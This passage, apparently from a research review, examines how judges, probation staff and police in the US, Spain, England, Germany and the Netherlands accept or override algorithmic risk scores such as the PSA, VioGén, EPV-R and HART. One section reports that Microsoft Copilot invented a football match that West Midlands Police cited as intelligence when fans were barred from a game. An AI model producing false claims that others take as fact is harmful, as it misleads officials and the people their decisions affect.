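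Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors about risk. This does not contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the figure is a minimum and they studied different judges. But it does show how much estimates of judges' errors depend on assuming that judges care only about misconduct. Rambachan found that an algorithm would do better than judges in the kinds of cases where they made systematic mistakes. Whether it should replace them in every case depended on how much one minds jailing people unnecessarily.

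### When the judge does better than the recommendation

In Dane County, where showing judges the PSA made no detectable difference to their error rate, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested how its recommendations would have done alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail and more errors about reoffending overall than judges deciding without help. This does not necessarily contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well a tool ranks people at whatever release rate the judge had chosen, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had written them, including its decisions about who should face cash bail.

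An invented example shows how a tool can do better in the first comparison and worse in the second. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released without bail. An error is either failing to set bail for one of those 20 or setting it for anyone else.

| Who decides | Defendants who face bail | Of those, would have misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 25 | 8 | 29 |
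| The tool, limited to the 25 highest scores | 25 | 9 | 27 |
| The tool, with the county's own cut-off | 40 | 12 | 36 |

The judge sets bail unnecessarily for 17 people and fails to set it for 12 who need it, a total of 29 errors. The tool ranks people slightly better than she does, and it would make fewer errors if it recommended bail for 25 people, as many as she sets it for. But a committee set the cutoff so that the tool recommends bail for 40, which makes its recommendations worse than her decisions. Similarly, Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail more often than judges set it when they hadn't seen the tool's printout, though the tool may also have ranked people poorly there.

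A judge who overrides a recommendation may therefore be correcting the committee's policy rather than the tool's forecast. She can be right to do so even if she predicts risk no better than the tool does. An agency could sometimes reduce overrides by moving the cut-off.

### Judges who follow the tool more often

Goh and colleagues want New York's judges to follow the tool more often. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study published by the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined what might happen if they did. Of the judges studied, 15% followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. The judges' age, previous job and area explained some of this variation, but half of it could not be explained by anything the researchers could observe.

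Judges who often followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often.

The rate covers all the defendants assigned to a judge. A rate for released defendants alone would have been less reassuring, because the same rate among three times as many released people would mean three times as many offences. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who seldom follow the tool could release more people without harming public safety. One possible reason is that the crimes detention prevents are offset by crimes it leads to later. Bechtel and colleagues cite research in which detention before trial made people more likely to miss court and be arrested later.

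However, Anwar and colleagues compared judges who already followed the tool at different rates, and did not test what happens when a reluctant judge is made to follow it more often. If a court ordered her to comply, she might follow the easy recommendations and resist the rest, or set conditions that the defendant could not meet. The order would also bind the minority of judges whose overrides improve on the tool. Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between how often judges override the tool and how well they do so.

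It isn't clear how a court could raise adherence to the tool. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* found no evidence that changing how reports present the results would give them more effect on release recommendations. Goh and colleagues propose training judges and regularly sending them evidence about the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges feedback on released defendants who later missed court or were arrested, so that judges can learn which details matter. Because that feedback would leave out the people in jail, it might do more to make judges cautious than to make them accurate.

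### Probation, parole and prison

Officers who write reports or supervise people in the community also override risk tools, usually upwards. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could recommend an override only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Judges, who didn't need approval, overrode the tool in 18% of cases, in both directions.

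The officers were harsher than the tool partly because it recommended release for about 84% of people, which meant that most possible overrides were upward. The approval rule may explain some of the rest. A supervisor who approves a downward override shares the blame if the defendant hurts someone, but is unlikely to be blamed if a defendant is jailed unnecessarily. A rule meant to discourage careless overrides could therefore mainly discourage lenient ones.

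Bechtel and colleagues warn that upward overrides can also weaken the tool. They cite a 2020 study by Cohen and others, which found that overrides were typically more restrictive than the tool. Suppose a probation office has 50 people in its high-risk band, of whom 20 will reoffend. Officers then move 25 people up from the low band, of whom three will reoffend. The share of the high band who reoffend falls from 40% to 31%, and officers now have 75 people to supervise closely instead of 50. Such overrides make sense only if the officers know something about those 25 people that raises their risk.

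In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including violent reoffending, and they can change the risk level it produces. They also score the prisoner on items that require professional judgement. As with DASH, a psychologist who disagrees with the likely result can therefore score an item differently without recording an override.

Parole boards have more information than bail judges, because they can read a prison file and question the prisoner. In 2017, Richard Berk published an evaluation of the machine-learning forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board had begun to use. The forecasts apparently did not change the share of prisoners the board released, but they did seem to change which ones. On balance, his evidence pointed to fewer later arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes. Berk had worked on the forecasts himself, so an independent study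 would make the result more convincing.

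## Police tools in use: acceptance rates and failures

Spanish police officers who use VioGén, a domestic violence risk assessment tool, may raise its rating but not lower it, whereas American judges can depart from a bail recommendation in either direction. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that officers had made more than 5.4 million assessments with it by July 2022.

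### The form, the score and the protection

When a woman reports her partner or former partner, an officer completes a form with 35 risk indicators covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. For example, the officer records whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the past six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. Under the ministry's guide, officers should let the woman tell her story rather than read out the items like a questionnaire. They should find the answers in her account and check them with other sources, such as neighbours and medical reports.

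The software adds up weighted points for the indicators the officer marked as present and sorts the total into one of five risk levels. The ministry keeps the current weights secret. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the thresholds for an earlier version of the form.

| Risk level | Points, version 4.0 | Police reassess within | Share of active cases, 2021 |
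|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.4 | – | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | Over 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% |

Women at the lower risk levels mainly get follow-up calls, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation that The Star republished. At higher levels, police patrol near a woman's home, offer her a place in a shelter and monitor the man's movements. At the extreme level, they guard her around the clock. One answer can matter a great deal because it can change her risk level. A woman with 21 points moves from low to medium if the officer marks one more indicator worth two points.

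Police can also stop following a case rated negligible risk, and occasionally one rated low risk, if no court order is in force and they have contacted the woman again and reassessed her risk. The officer can still keep the case open if the circumstances call for it. Officers who can't lower a rating therefore still have some discretion over how long protection lasts.

The developers wanted thresholds that would miss few women in danger and put most serious cases above medium, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to suit the resources available to protect them. A "low" rating therefore partly reflects the resources the police had when the developers set the thresholds. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, Eticas overstates this by claiming that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as it has resources for. The thresholds are fixed, so they do not change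 when a police station runs out of officers.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which uses 13 of the 35 indicators to estimate the risk of homicide. If that risk is high, the software raises a negligible or low rating to medium or high and recommends that a forensic specialist examine the case. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). An officer who always accepted the software's rating would have rated some women low risk before the change and very similar women high risk after it.

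### Where the 95% figure comes from

Officers keep VioGén's rating in about 95% of cases, according to the best-known figure on the system. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits the figure to Eticas, which took it from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also cites a study from 2014. Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, but The Star's version of the article doesn't say whether they had counted again. The only dated source for the figure therefore predates version 4.0 of the form and the homicide calculation.

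Eticas also changes the figure's meaning in one passage, where it writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the rating, rather than that officers kept 95% of ratings. If every officer raised one rating in 20, officers would keep 95% of ratings, but none of them would accept the software's rating every time.

Even a new count of how often officers keep VioGén's ratings would not show how much the software influences them. It would also be a poor measure of agreement, because officers are not allowed to lower a rating. Suppose that officers deciding without VioGén would give 75 of 100 women the same rating as the software, 10 a higher one and 15 a lower one. With VioGén, they raise five of the 10 and keep the rest of the ratings. They have kept 95% of the ratings, but 20 women have a different rating from the one an officer would have chosen. In 15 of those cases the officer was not allowed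 to change the rating, so only the other five could reflect deference to the software.

Officers also influence the rating before they see it. They must decide whether a man's jealousy is excessive, or whether a woman was forced into sex if she gave in because she feared another screaming row. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every indicator requires such a judgement. An officer who has already made those judgements may see no reason to change the result.

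Eticas concludes that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system. The 95% acceptance rate doesn't establish this, but Eticas also cites a 2020 finding by Estévez Mendoza that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. If so, this is better evidence of undue influence, because an officer's workload doesn't affect how dangerous a man is. One Spanish police union says that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

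Sanz Gallardo argues that the rating becomes a "concealed decision" through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Anchoring can't affect the first interview, because the officer conducts it before the software produces a rating. It is more likely to be a problem at later reassessments, or for a judge who receives the rating with the police file.

Accepting a rating can also be sensible. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the ministry on VioGén, says investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience, and that without the software a young officer seeing a victim late at night might miss the danger. If the officer accepts a high rating because the form made her ask about suicide threats, the tool has improved her judgement.

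### Women killed after a low rating

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. A police report noted that she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them.

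A better formula might not have helped if the officer had little information to enter. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received a low rating because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

The New York Times found risk ratings for 98 women in homicide reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The ministry declined to release the ratings for all 247.

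The 55 deaths are hard to interpret without knowing how many women received low ratings. In 2024, 83% of active cases were rated negligible or low. If the ratings were unrelated to homicide, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been in that group, rather than 55. The ratings therefore seem to give some indication of who is in the most danger, but more than half of the women killed were still in the group that gets the least protection.

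This comparison is rough, since the deaths happened over many years and the 83% comes from one year. Protection may also have saved some women with higher ratings. An earlier set of deaths gives a less favourable result. AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked document on 15 women who were killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Fourteen of the women (93%) had a low or "non-specific" rating, compared with about 94% of all active cases in the bottom two levels in 2015. Fifteen deaths are too few to judge a tool by, but in that group the ratings did not distinguish the women who died from those in other cases.

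The ministry replied that the ratings of homicide victims are misleading, because some women died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. Both are fair objections to counting every death as a wrong forecast. The ministry also called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had reduced violence, and said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. That fall doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software rather than from other changes in policing and the courts.

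Homicide is also very hard to predict because it is rare. About three in 10,000 women who reported violence were later killed. In tests on past cases, the homicide calculation identified just over 80% of the women who were killed and wrongly flagged about 40% of the others. If it performed equally well on 10,000 new reports, it would flag two or three women who would otherwise be killed and about 4,000 who would not. An officer cannot easily tell which group a flagged woman is in.

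VioGén is better at identifying women who will not soon report another attack. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study by the tool's developers that followed 407 women for three months:

| VioGén rating | Women | Reported another attack |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 211 | 3 |
| Low, medium or high | 196 | 17 |

The developers counted a "low" rating as a correct warning, although women with that rating receive little protection. The study therefore doesn't test how well the tool separates low from medium risk, the distinction that matters more to the woman and to the officer deciding whether to raise her rating. In the ministry's own figures, 14% of women with a low rating and 8% with a negligible one reported being harmed again, which suggests that the low group is far from safe.

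Relying on reports can also lead a tool to underestimate danger. In a sample of assessments from 2019, 18% of women born in Spain reported another attack within a year, compared with 9% of women born abroad. The developers give no weight to where a woman was born. Yet between 2015 and 2021, killings by a partner or former partner after an earlier complaint numbered about 2.5 per million Spanish-born women and about 12.9 per million foreign-born women. This gap is partly because foreign-born women are more likely to make a complaint. Martínez Garay suspects that they are also less likely to return to the police after another attack, because they fear deportation or depend on the man for money. If so, the records understate their risk, and an officer who trusts the rating will underestimate it too.

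### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced VioGén 2. The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Government agencies can share information more easily, and some victims receive a personalised protection plan. Officials said the changes were a long-planned update, not a response to criticism.

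Removing the lowest label may stop an officer or judge from taking "no risk" as a guarantee that the woman is safe. The change will protect her better only if the police also do more for women at the new lowest level. In November 2024, about 85% of the more than 100,000 active cases were rated as having little risk. The extra questions could help with cases like Luz's if officers have time to ask them properly, but they might only make the form longer for an officer who has 100 victims to look after.

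Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform gives officers more room for their own judgement. The simplest way to find out would be to have officers record their own view before they see the rating, but the changes she and The Star describe do not include this step. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested it in 2024. It would encourage officers to think for themselves and let the ministry measure how often their unaided judgement matches the rating, which the 95% figure does not measure.

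### When a police score reaches a judge

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court near Seville with a black eye to ask for a restraining order against her husband. The day before, VioGén had rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused the order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger and protect her properly.

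In Castellón in 2018, a judge refused to stop a man from seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk to their mother as low. Seven months later, the man killed both girls. The police tool was designed to estimate the danger to the mother, not to her children, and the ministry added specific alerts for children only in 2019.

A rating that suits one decision can also overstate the danger for another. VioGén's developers accept many false alarms so that the police miss fewer women in danger. This is reasonable when the result is an extra patrol, which places very little burden on the man. Martínez Garay warns that it would be much harder to justify if judges used the same rating to jail men before trial. Her team found no sign that judges commonly do this, and concluded that they give VioGén's ratings fairly little weight. The two refusals show that a rating can contribute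 to a disastrous decision, but not that Spanish judges usually defer to it.

Judges in the Basque Country receive scores from a different police tool, the EPV-R. Officers score 20 items about the couple, the violence and the man's behaviour, then send the result to court with their report. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) draws on an interview with a judge there. The judge saw the score but not the answers behind it, and had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what it was based on. Defence lawyers can use a low score to argue against protection.

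Officers sometimes leave items on the EPV-R blank. The tool then fills the gaps with an average, and nobody tells the judge, who can't distinguish a score based on 20 answers from one based on far fewer. "Low risk" means only that the man seems less dangerous than other men whom women have reported to the police, but the judge may take it to mean that he is harmless.

The accuracy of the original version, the EPV, depended heavily on where its developers set the cut-off. They tested it on 1,081 men, 269 of whom had committed severe violence.

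| Cut-off for "high risk" | Severe cases above it | Severe cases below it | Other cases above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 6 points | 224 | 45 | 444 |

The developers chose a cutoff of 10 points. Valdivia and colleagues object that this misses more than half of the severe cases, and that in domestic violence a missed case is worse than a false alarm. However, a man with between five and nine points counts as moderate risk, which means that many of the 140 would not have reached a judge as "low". The test also compared men by what they had already done, so it is weak evidence of how well the tool predicts violence. The developers changed the scoring for the EPV-R but did not publish an equivalent test of the new version.

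A judge can still disagree with the score. In 2018 a woman whom Valdivia and colleagues call M reported her former husband, who kept walking around her building and ringing her entryphone. He had not threatened to kill her, and the EPV-R rated him as low risk. The judge knew about earlier complaints and a previous restraining order, decided that M was in serious danger and proposed a new order. But Valdivia and colleagues report that the score is sometimes the only indication of risk before the court.

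### HART and the officers' own forecasts

Durham Constabulary in England has a set of forecasts by officers to compare with its tool's, a comparison missing from Spain's 95% figure. The force and researchers from the University of Cambridge built the tool, a custody model called HART, using about 104,000 past custody records. HART was a random forest of 509 decision trees that used 34 facts, mostly about the suspect's criminal history, to forecast whether he would commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none in the next two years. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate a suspect's risk than to miss a dangerous suspect.

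Custody officers' own forecasts matched HART's in only about 56% of cases. If the officers had accepted HART's output 95% of the time, as officers do in the hypothetical Force B, they would have changed at least 39 of every 100 forecasts to match it.

The low agreement between officers and HART doesn't show which was right. HART's forecasts were correct a little over 60% of the time, so a custody officer had good reason not to treat them as facts. An officer who gave a suspect a lower rating might also just have been less cautious than HART's designers.

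Durham police have since stopped using HART, citing the resources they would need to keep refining the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements. Critics had also objected to its use of postcodes, which could count against people from poor areas. HART's retirement is therefore not evidence that officers ignored the model or relied on it too much.

### False intelligence and hidden alerts

AI output can enter police intelligence without the label that a risk score carries. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The police report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI.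 In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence, explaining that the false reference had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Anyone could have checked the match in a minute. The police inspectorate, which reviewed the affair for the home secretary, found several other errors and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. This resembles selective adherence more than blind trust in a machine, because the officers had a false claim that suited their case and nobody in the force examined it closely. The advisory group presumably took the claim for ordinary police intelligence, so it had no particular reason to ask whether software had made it up.

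In the United States, software can prompt a police stop without the officer citing it as a reason. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol records number plates with a network of cameras and uses an algorithm to flag vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Agents can then ask local police to stop the driver, and the police may give a different reason, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. In Texas, sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott after a request from the Border Patrol, searched his truck and found nothing.

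An officer in this position might truthfully say that she saw the driver speeding and decided to stop him, even though dozens of other drivers may have been speeding on the same road and she picked this one because of the alert. Her very wide discretion over traffic offences makes the software's influence hard to see. A court that examined only the traffic offence would find a lawful decision by a human officer.

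### The cases that nobody reports

Schott's stop became public because he sued. Most drivers whom the police stop and let go never learn that an algorithm had flagged them. Newspapers report on a woman who dies after a low rating, but not on the thousands with the same rating who suffer no further attack. Successes occasionally become public too. Ángeles Carmona, who heads a Spanish judicial body on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville whom VioGén had rated high risk and who had to wear a tracking wristband. Police saw his signal moving quickly towards the victim's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow.

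Officers' corrections are even less visible. If they raised 5% of VioGén's 5.4 million ratings, they did so about 270,000 times. Some of those women may be alive because an officer distrusted the software, but murders that were prevented don't get reported. It is also impossible to count the officers who noticed a mistake while filling in the form and fixed it before the rating appeared.

The ministry's records could show whether officers raise the right ratings, although the extra protection would prevent some of the attacks that would have confirmed their decisions. Researchers outside the ministry have struggled to get usable data. When Martínez Garay's team asked for samples, the first had no data on repeat attacks. The second instead counted certain police reassessments, which were about twice as numerous as violent repeat attacks.

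## What interviews and observation show inside police forces

Researchers have interviewed police staff and observed them at work, mainly in Germany, the Netherlands and England, to learn why officers keep a tool's rating and what they do with it afterwards. Acceptance rates such as VioGén's 95% do not measure either of these. Most of the software in these studies scores places or known offenders.

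### Berlin and Amsterdam

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared the police forces of Berlin and Amsterdam. They chose these two because the forces had similar software for forecasting where crime was likely but differed as organisations. They interviewed staff at different levels of each force and read policy documents.

Berlin's system, KrimPro, divides the city into 4,500 squares, each 400 metres across, and gives every square a daily risk score for burglary. A square that enters the high-risk group stays there for three days. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) also marks areas where the risk of crime is higher than usual. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a summary of the study, describes how the forces used them:

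| | Berlin (KrimPro) | Amsterdam (CAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Colour-coded maps, sent out as PDFs | Heat map on which users can select types of crime |
| Who works with the forecast | Local police stations | Intelligence specialists |
| What the force expects | Staff follow the forecast, and managers check | Specialists use the forecast but can depart from it |

Lorenz (2019), in *The algocracy*, found that Berlin's police force ran its crime forecasting system, KrimPro, centrally and promoted its use through rewards and the chain of command. Staff at local stations felt strong pressure to follow the system, although they had no training in it and could not see how it worked. Its forecasts standardised the work of the officers who planned local operations. Meijer and colleagues call this pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which software strengthens existing hierarchical control.

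In Amsterdam, the intelligence specialists combined CAS forecasts with their own knowledge when they wrote weekly reports and daily briefings. Most interviewees there thought CAS could help them, though a minority of the specialists saw no added value in it. Meijer and colleagues call this pattern an "algorithmic colleague" because the software supports professional judgement.

They attribute the difference to administrative culture. In Berlin, police saw a force as legitimate if it was run rationally, with support from algorithms. In Amsterdam, legitimacy depended on the quality of the professionals' work, so the force treated the software as an aid to them. *The Organization in the Loop* makes a related argument, based on predictive policing in Germany, that organisations both enable and restrict what algorithms can do.

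It is hard to be sure from only two cities that culture was the cause. The software also differed in ways that affect autonomy, since an Amsterdam specialist could adjust her map while a Berlin planner received a fixed file. But the organisations chose to send out PDFs in Berlin and to give the work to specialists in Amsterdam without any technical need to do so, which partly supports Meijer and colleagues' explanation. A police chief who wanted to turn a "cage" into a "colleague" would probably have to change the software and the jobs around it as well as managers' attitudes.

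Intelligence specialists in the Amsterdam force regard CAS as a "colleague", but most of the force never sees it. Patrol officers learn in briefings which streets need attention, and they may have no more say in choosing them than patrol officers in Berlin.

### An English force that ranks offenders

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, interviewed seven people in a mid-sized English force in 2018, including a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers. Since 2016 the force had been automatically scoring the suspects and convicted offenders in its database:

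score = risk of reoffending × total harm

The first figure comes from a decision tree that uses offences from the past two years. The second adds up points for every offence in a person's career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. A man who committed a murder decades ago and has a reoffending risk of 0.1 would score 10 (0.1 × 100). If he then committed a minor offence and his risk rose to 0.5, his score would rise to about 50, mostly because of the old murder. An officer who sees the jump has to work out whether the man has become dangerous again.

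The officers filtered the list by area, age, offence or date of release from custody, depending on their job, rather than simply working down it from the top. They already knew many of the people who remained. When they didn't recognise someone, they could open the case files on the same platform.

These checks caught at least one mistake. Police had arrested a woman and more than 20 others in a murder inquiry but had not charged her. The arrest put her on the force's most wanted list, although the score was supposed to count only convictions and cases still before the courts. Officers removed her from the list.

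In another case, a neighbour reported an incident between two brothers, and the officers who attended did not recognise the danger. The software gave the incident a high score, and a colleague looked into why. The files showed that one brother, who had made a threat, might well stab the other, so the force put much stronger safeguards in place. Like the custody sergeant who learned about two broken bail conditions, these officers made a better decision because the software led them to relevant facts.

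Officers also had priorities that the score did not reflect. The neighbourhood sergeant had to deal with people who used drugs on the street and regularly committed minor offences. This behaviour mattered to residents but added few points to the score. A detective described a woman who received threats by post and was later stabbed. The software gave no clear warning because the case developed quickly and there was no earlier record to count.

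Even when the officers agreed with the ranking, they had to decide how far down the list to go. Working with one offender took three to six months, but new names reached the top every week or two. The force had no policy on when to drop one person for another. The chief inspector said he relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage perhaps the top one or two.

### Protection from blame

Officers in Marciniak's study valued the scores partly because they were afraid of missing something. One offender manager said his team could not monitor everyone arrested for burglary or robbery, and the software flagged people they might have missed. The scores also made decisions easier to defend. If officers looked into a high score and decided it reflected only old offences, they could later show that they had considered it.

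But the same score could count against an officer who had not looked at it. The chief inspector feared that after a serious incident somebody would ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Marciniak concludes that the scores became an "obligatory passage point", meaning that officers had to take them into account whenever they decided whom to prioritise, though they could still disagree with them.

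In Kentucky, a recommendation for leniency may have protected judges who released people. In England, by contrast, a high score made it riskier for officers to do nothing. An officer who would otherwise never have thought about an offender now had to explain why she left him alone. This took some of her time and attention even if she always reached her own conclusion.

The scores also supported managers' earlier decision to disband teams that concentrated on particular types of crime and give priority to high-risk individuals. A man wanted for shoplifting could become a priority because of what else he had done. Green and Chen found that scores could change people's priorities without anyone intending it, but this force intended the change. Officers could dispute individual names on the list but had less say over whether a list of dangerous people should determine their work.

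Marciniak interviewed seven "power users", who had adopted the software early or used it a lot. One was the manager responsible for encouraging its use, who introduced the others. They may have described careful checks that less enthusiastic or busier colleagues would skip. The fear of blame they reported is easier to believe, because people who liked the software had little reason to invent a drawback.

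### Officers who doubt the forecasts

In *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey found more scepticism among the 40 people they interviewed from four UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. The interviewees included front-line officers, analysts and people developing the software.

One chief inspector wanted patrols to work like Uber, with an app that would alert an officer to a nearby hotspot, let her accept the job with a tap, and perhaps tell her to patrol there on foot for 20 minutes. He and a software developer expected officers to resist, so they suggested awarding points for visiting hotspots and publishing the scores. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, paying people to agree with a program did make them agree more often.

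Many officers who had used forecasting software were unimpressed. The head of a gangs unit said, "I'm not sure I need an algorithm to tell me where to patrol". A detective inspector who tried a tool for domestic violence found that it mostly flagged people she already expected to offend. Others worried about bias. Police disproportionately stop and search young Black men, so a forecast based on those stops would send officers back to them, and the extra patrols would produce more records from the same places.

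If these officers were right that the forecasts were obvious, the software had little influence on them, as in the invented Force A. But a forecast can easily seem obvious after someone has seen it, and these officers, unlike Durham's custody officers, had not made their own forecasts to compare with the software's.

Dutch officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment followed advice that matched their own judgement, whereas these British officers tended to dismiss such advice as useless. In both cases, an officer may do what she would have done without the advice.

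The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey report these intentions but did not test whether the officers acted on them. If officers left the software on but rarely followed it, a force that counted how many had the app open would overestimate its use. Awarding points for visits might not help much either, because an officer could drive through a hotspot to collect the points and then go where she had already planned to go.

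### A dashboard that only the inspectors liked

Officers may also ignore a tool because it is awkward to use. Babuta's *Behavioural Analytics in Policing* evaluated a dashboard that one of the UK's largest police forces tested in two offender management units from October 2021 to May 2022. The dashboard gave each offender a score for the harm of their current offending and a machine-learning estimate of how likely they were to go on to do more serious harm.

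Seventeen people used the dashboard, and 11 answered Babuta's survey. None of the nine constables and sergeants found either part useful or thought the dashboard was better than the system it replaced. Both inspectors found both parts useful and preferred the dashboard. Babuta also held interviews and focus groups, though his thesis gives the number of participants as 15 in one place and eight in another.

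Many of the complaints were practical. A constable said it took up to five minutes to load one person's details. Another found 900 high-scoring offenders in the area and refused to go through them all. Some people with high scores were already in prison, while some young people whom a sergeant considered a significant risk were not among the high scorers. The training was an hour over Skype, and one sergeant reported being "as confused as when I started".

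Before evaluating the dashboard, Babuta interviewed seven criminal justice practitioners, five of them from the police, about such tools in general. They raised the concern, among others, that officers might be reluctant to contradict an algorithm. The constables and sergeants in the pilot hardly faced that problem, because none of those surveyed used the harm score regularly. They relied on their own judgement, but this is weak evidence that they would do the same with a tool that worked well. With faster software and better training, they might have used the scores more and found it harder to disagree with them.

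The inspectors had different needs. One thought officers assessed risk too inconsistently and wanted a common standard. Inspectors used the scores to check which offenders the probation service had selected, to find people under 25 whom nobody was actively managing, and to justify removing people from supervision. The scores can protect an officer who stops supervising someone with a low score, and leave an officer open to criticism for doing nothing about someone with a high one.

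Two inspectors are a very small sample, and both were overseeing the pilot, so they had a reason to want it to succeed. They had also sent out the invitations to take part in the evaluation, which may have made their junior colleagues more cautious about criticising the dashboard. This makes the negative answers more convincing.

### Between the forecast and the patrol

In some forces, intelligence staff rework a forecast before anyone acts on it. Egbert and Leese spent three years on field research in Germany and Switzerland for their book *Criminal Futures* (2020). According to Marciniak's summary of their findings, analysts adjusted the software's settings, corrected its inputs and overruled its results. Deciding as a team made them more willing to overrule the results.

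In the Netherlands, Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues found that intelligence analysts largely abandoned the automated predictions they were supposed to pass on. Police managers wanted to know why they should target an area, which they could not learn from a prediction alone.

Suppose the software marks a street as high risk for burglary tonight. The manager asks why, and the analyst can't say. The analyst reads the latest crime reports, notices three break-ins through back gardens two streets away, and recommends a patrol there instead. The manager now has a reason he can give his officers, but the forecast may be worse, because the easiest pattern to explain is not always the best predictor of crime.

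The analyst in this example has gained influence because the manager relies on her to interpret the software and cannot easily check what she tells him, but the patrol officer has not. If the officer's sergeant says that the location came from "the system", the officer may blame the software for a wasted evening even though the analyst had rejected its forecast.

Police can also find a tool useful without needing its advice. ALGOPOL (2023), a research project on algorithms in the Dutch police, concluded that a tool called the IRCT could help by structuring information, but that its advice was not relevant to the work. In a separate study, the project found that explanations greatly increased citizens' trust in the system's advice. Public trust in a tool's advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice affects what police do.

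### The people who design the screen

Data staff help determine what analysts and officers see. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, call them "system-level bureaucrats". The term recalls Bovens and Zouridis's account of discretion moving from front-line officials to the designers of computer systems.

In the police force Marciniak studied, the harm scores weighted violent crime more heavily relative to property crime than a published index of crime harm did. A prolific burglar would therefore rank lower than under the index, however serious local officers thought burglary was. Officers could correct errors in the records but had few other ways to change a score.

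The force Babuta studied decided for ethical reasons not to score people arrested but not charged. It still monitored and assessed these people without the dashboard. Sergeants had to look for them elsewhere, which made the dashboard less useful and led sergeants to trust it less.

The two English forces also gave officers different ways to question a score. In the force Marciniak studied, officers could filter the list by offence and open the files behind a score. In the force Babuta studied, officers might see only the label "acquisitive", which did not distinguish burglary from robbery, and had to search another system to find out why someone had scored highly. This may help explain why Marciniak's officers used the scores to start their own inquiries while Babuta's mostly gave up on them. The groups also differed in enthusiasm, since Marciniak interviewed keen users and Babuta studied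 officers whose force required them to test the dashboard.

Scores can also increase the power of managers who don't know an area well. In the force Marciniak studied, senior officers with less direct knowledge of local conditions used the scores as a reference point in meetings about resources, which gave them a way to challenge the neighbourhood sergeant's judgement. The sergeant could still argue that street drug use needed attention, but had to explain why it didn't show up in the data. One interviewee worried about "faceless policing".

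### What officers say and what they do

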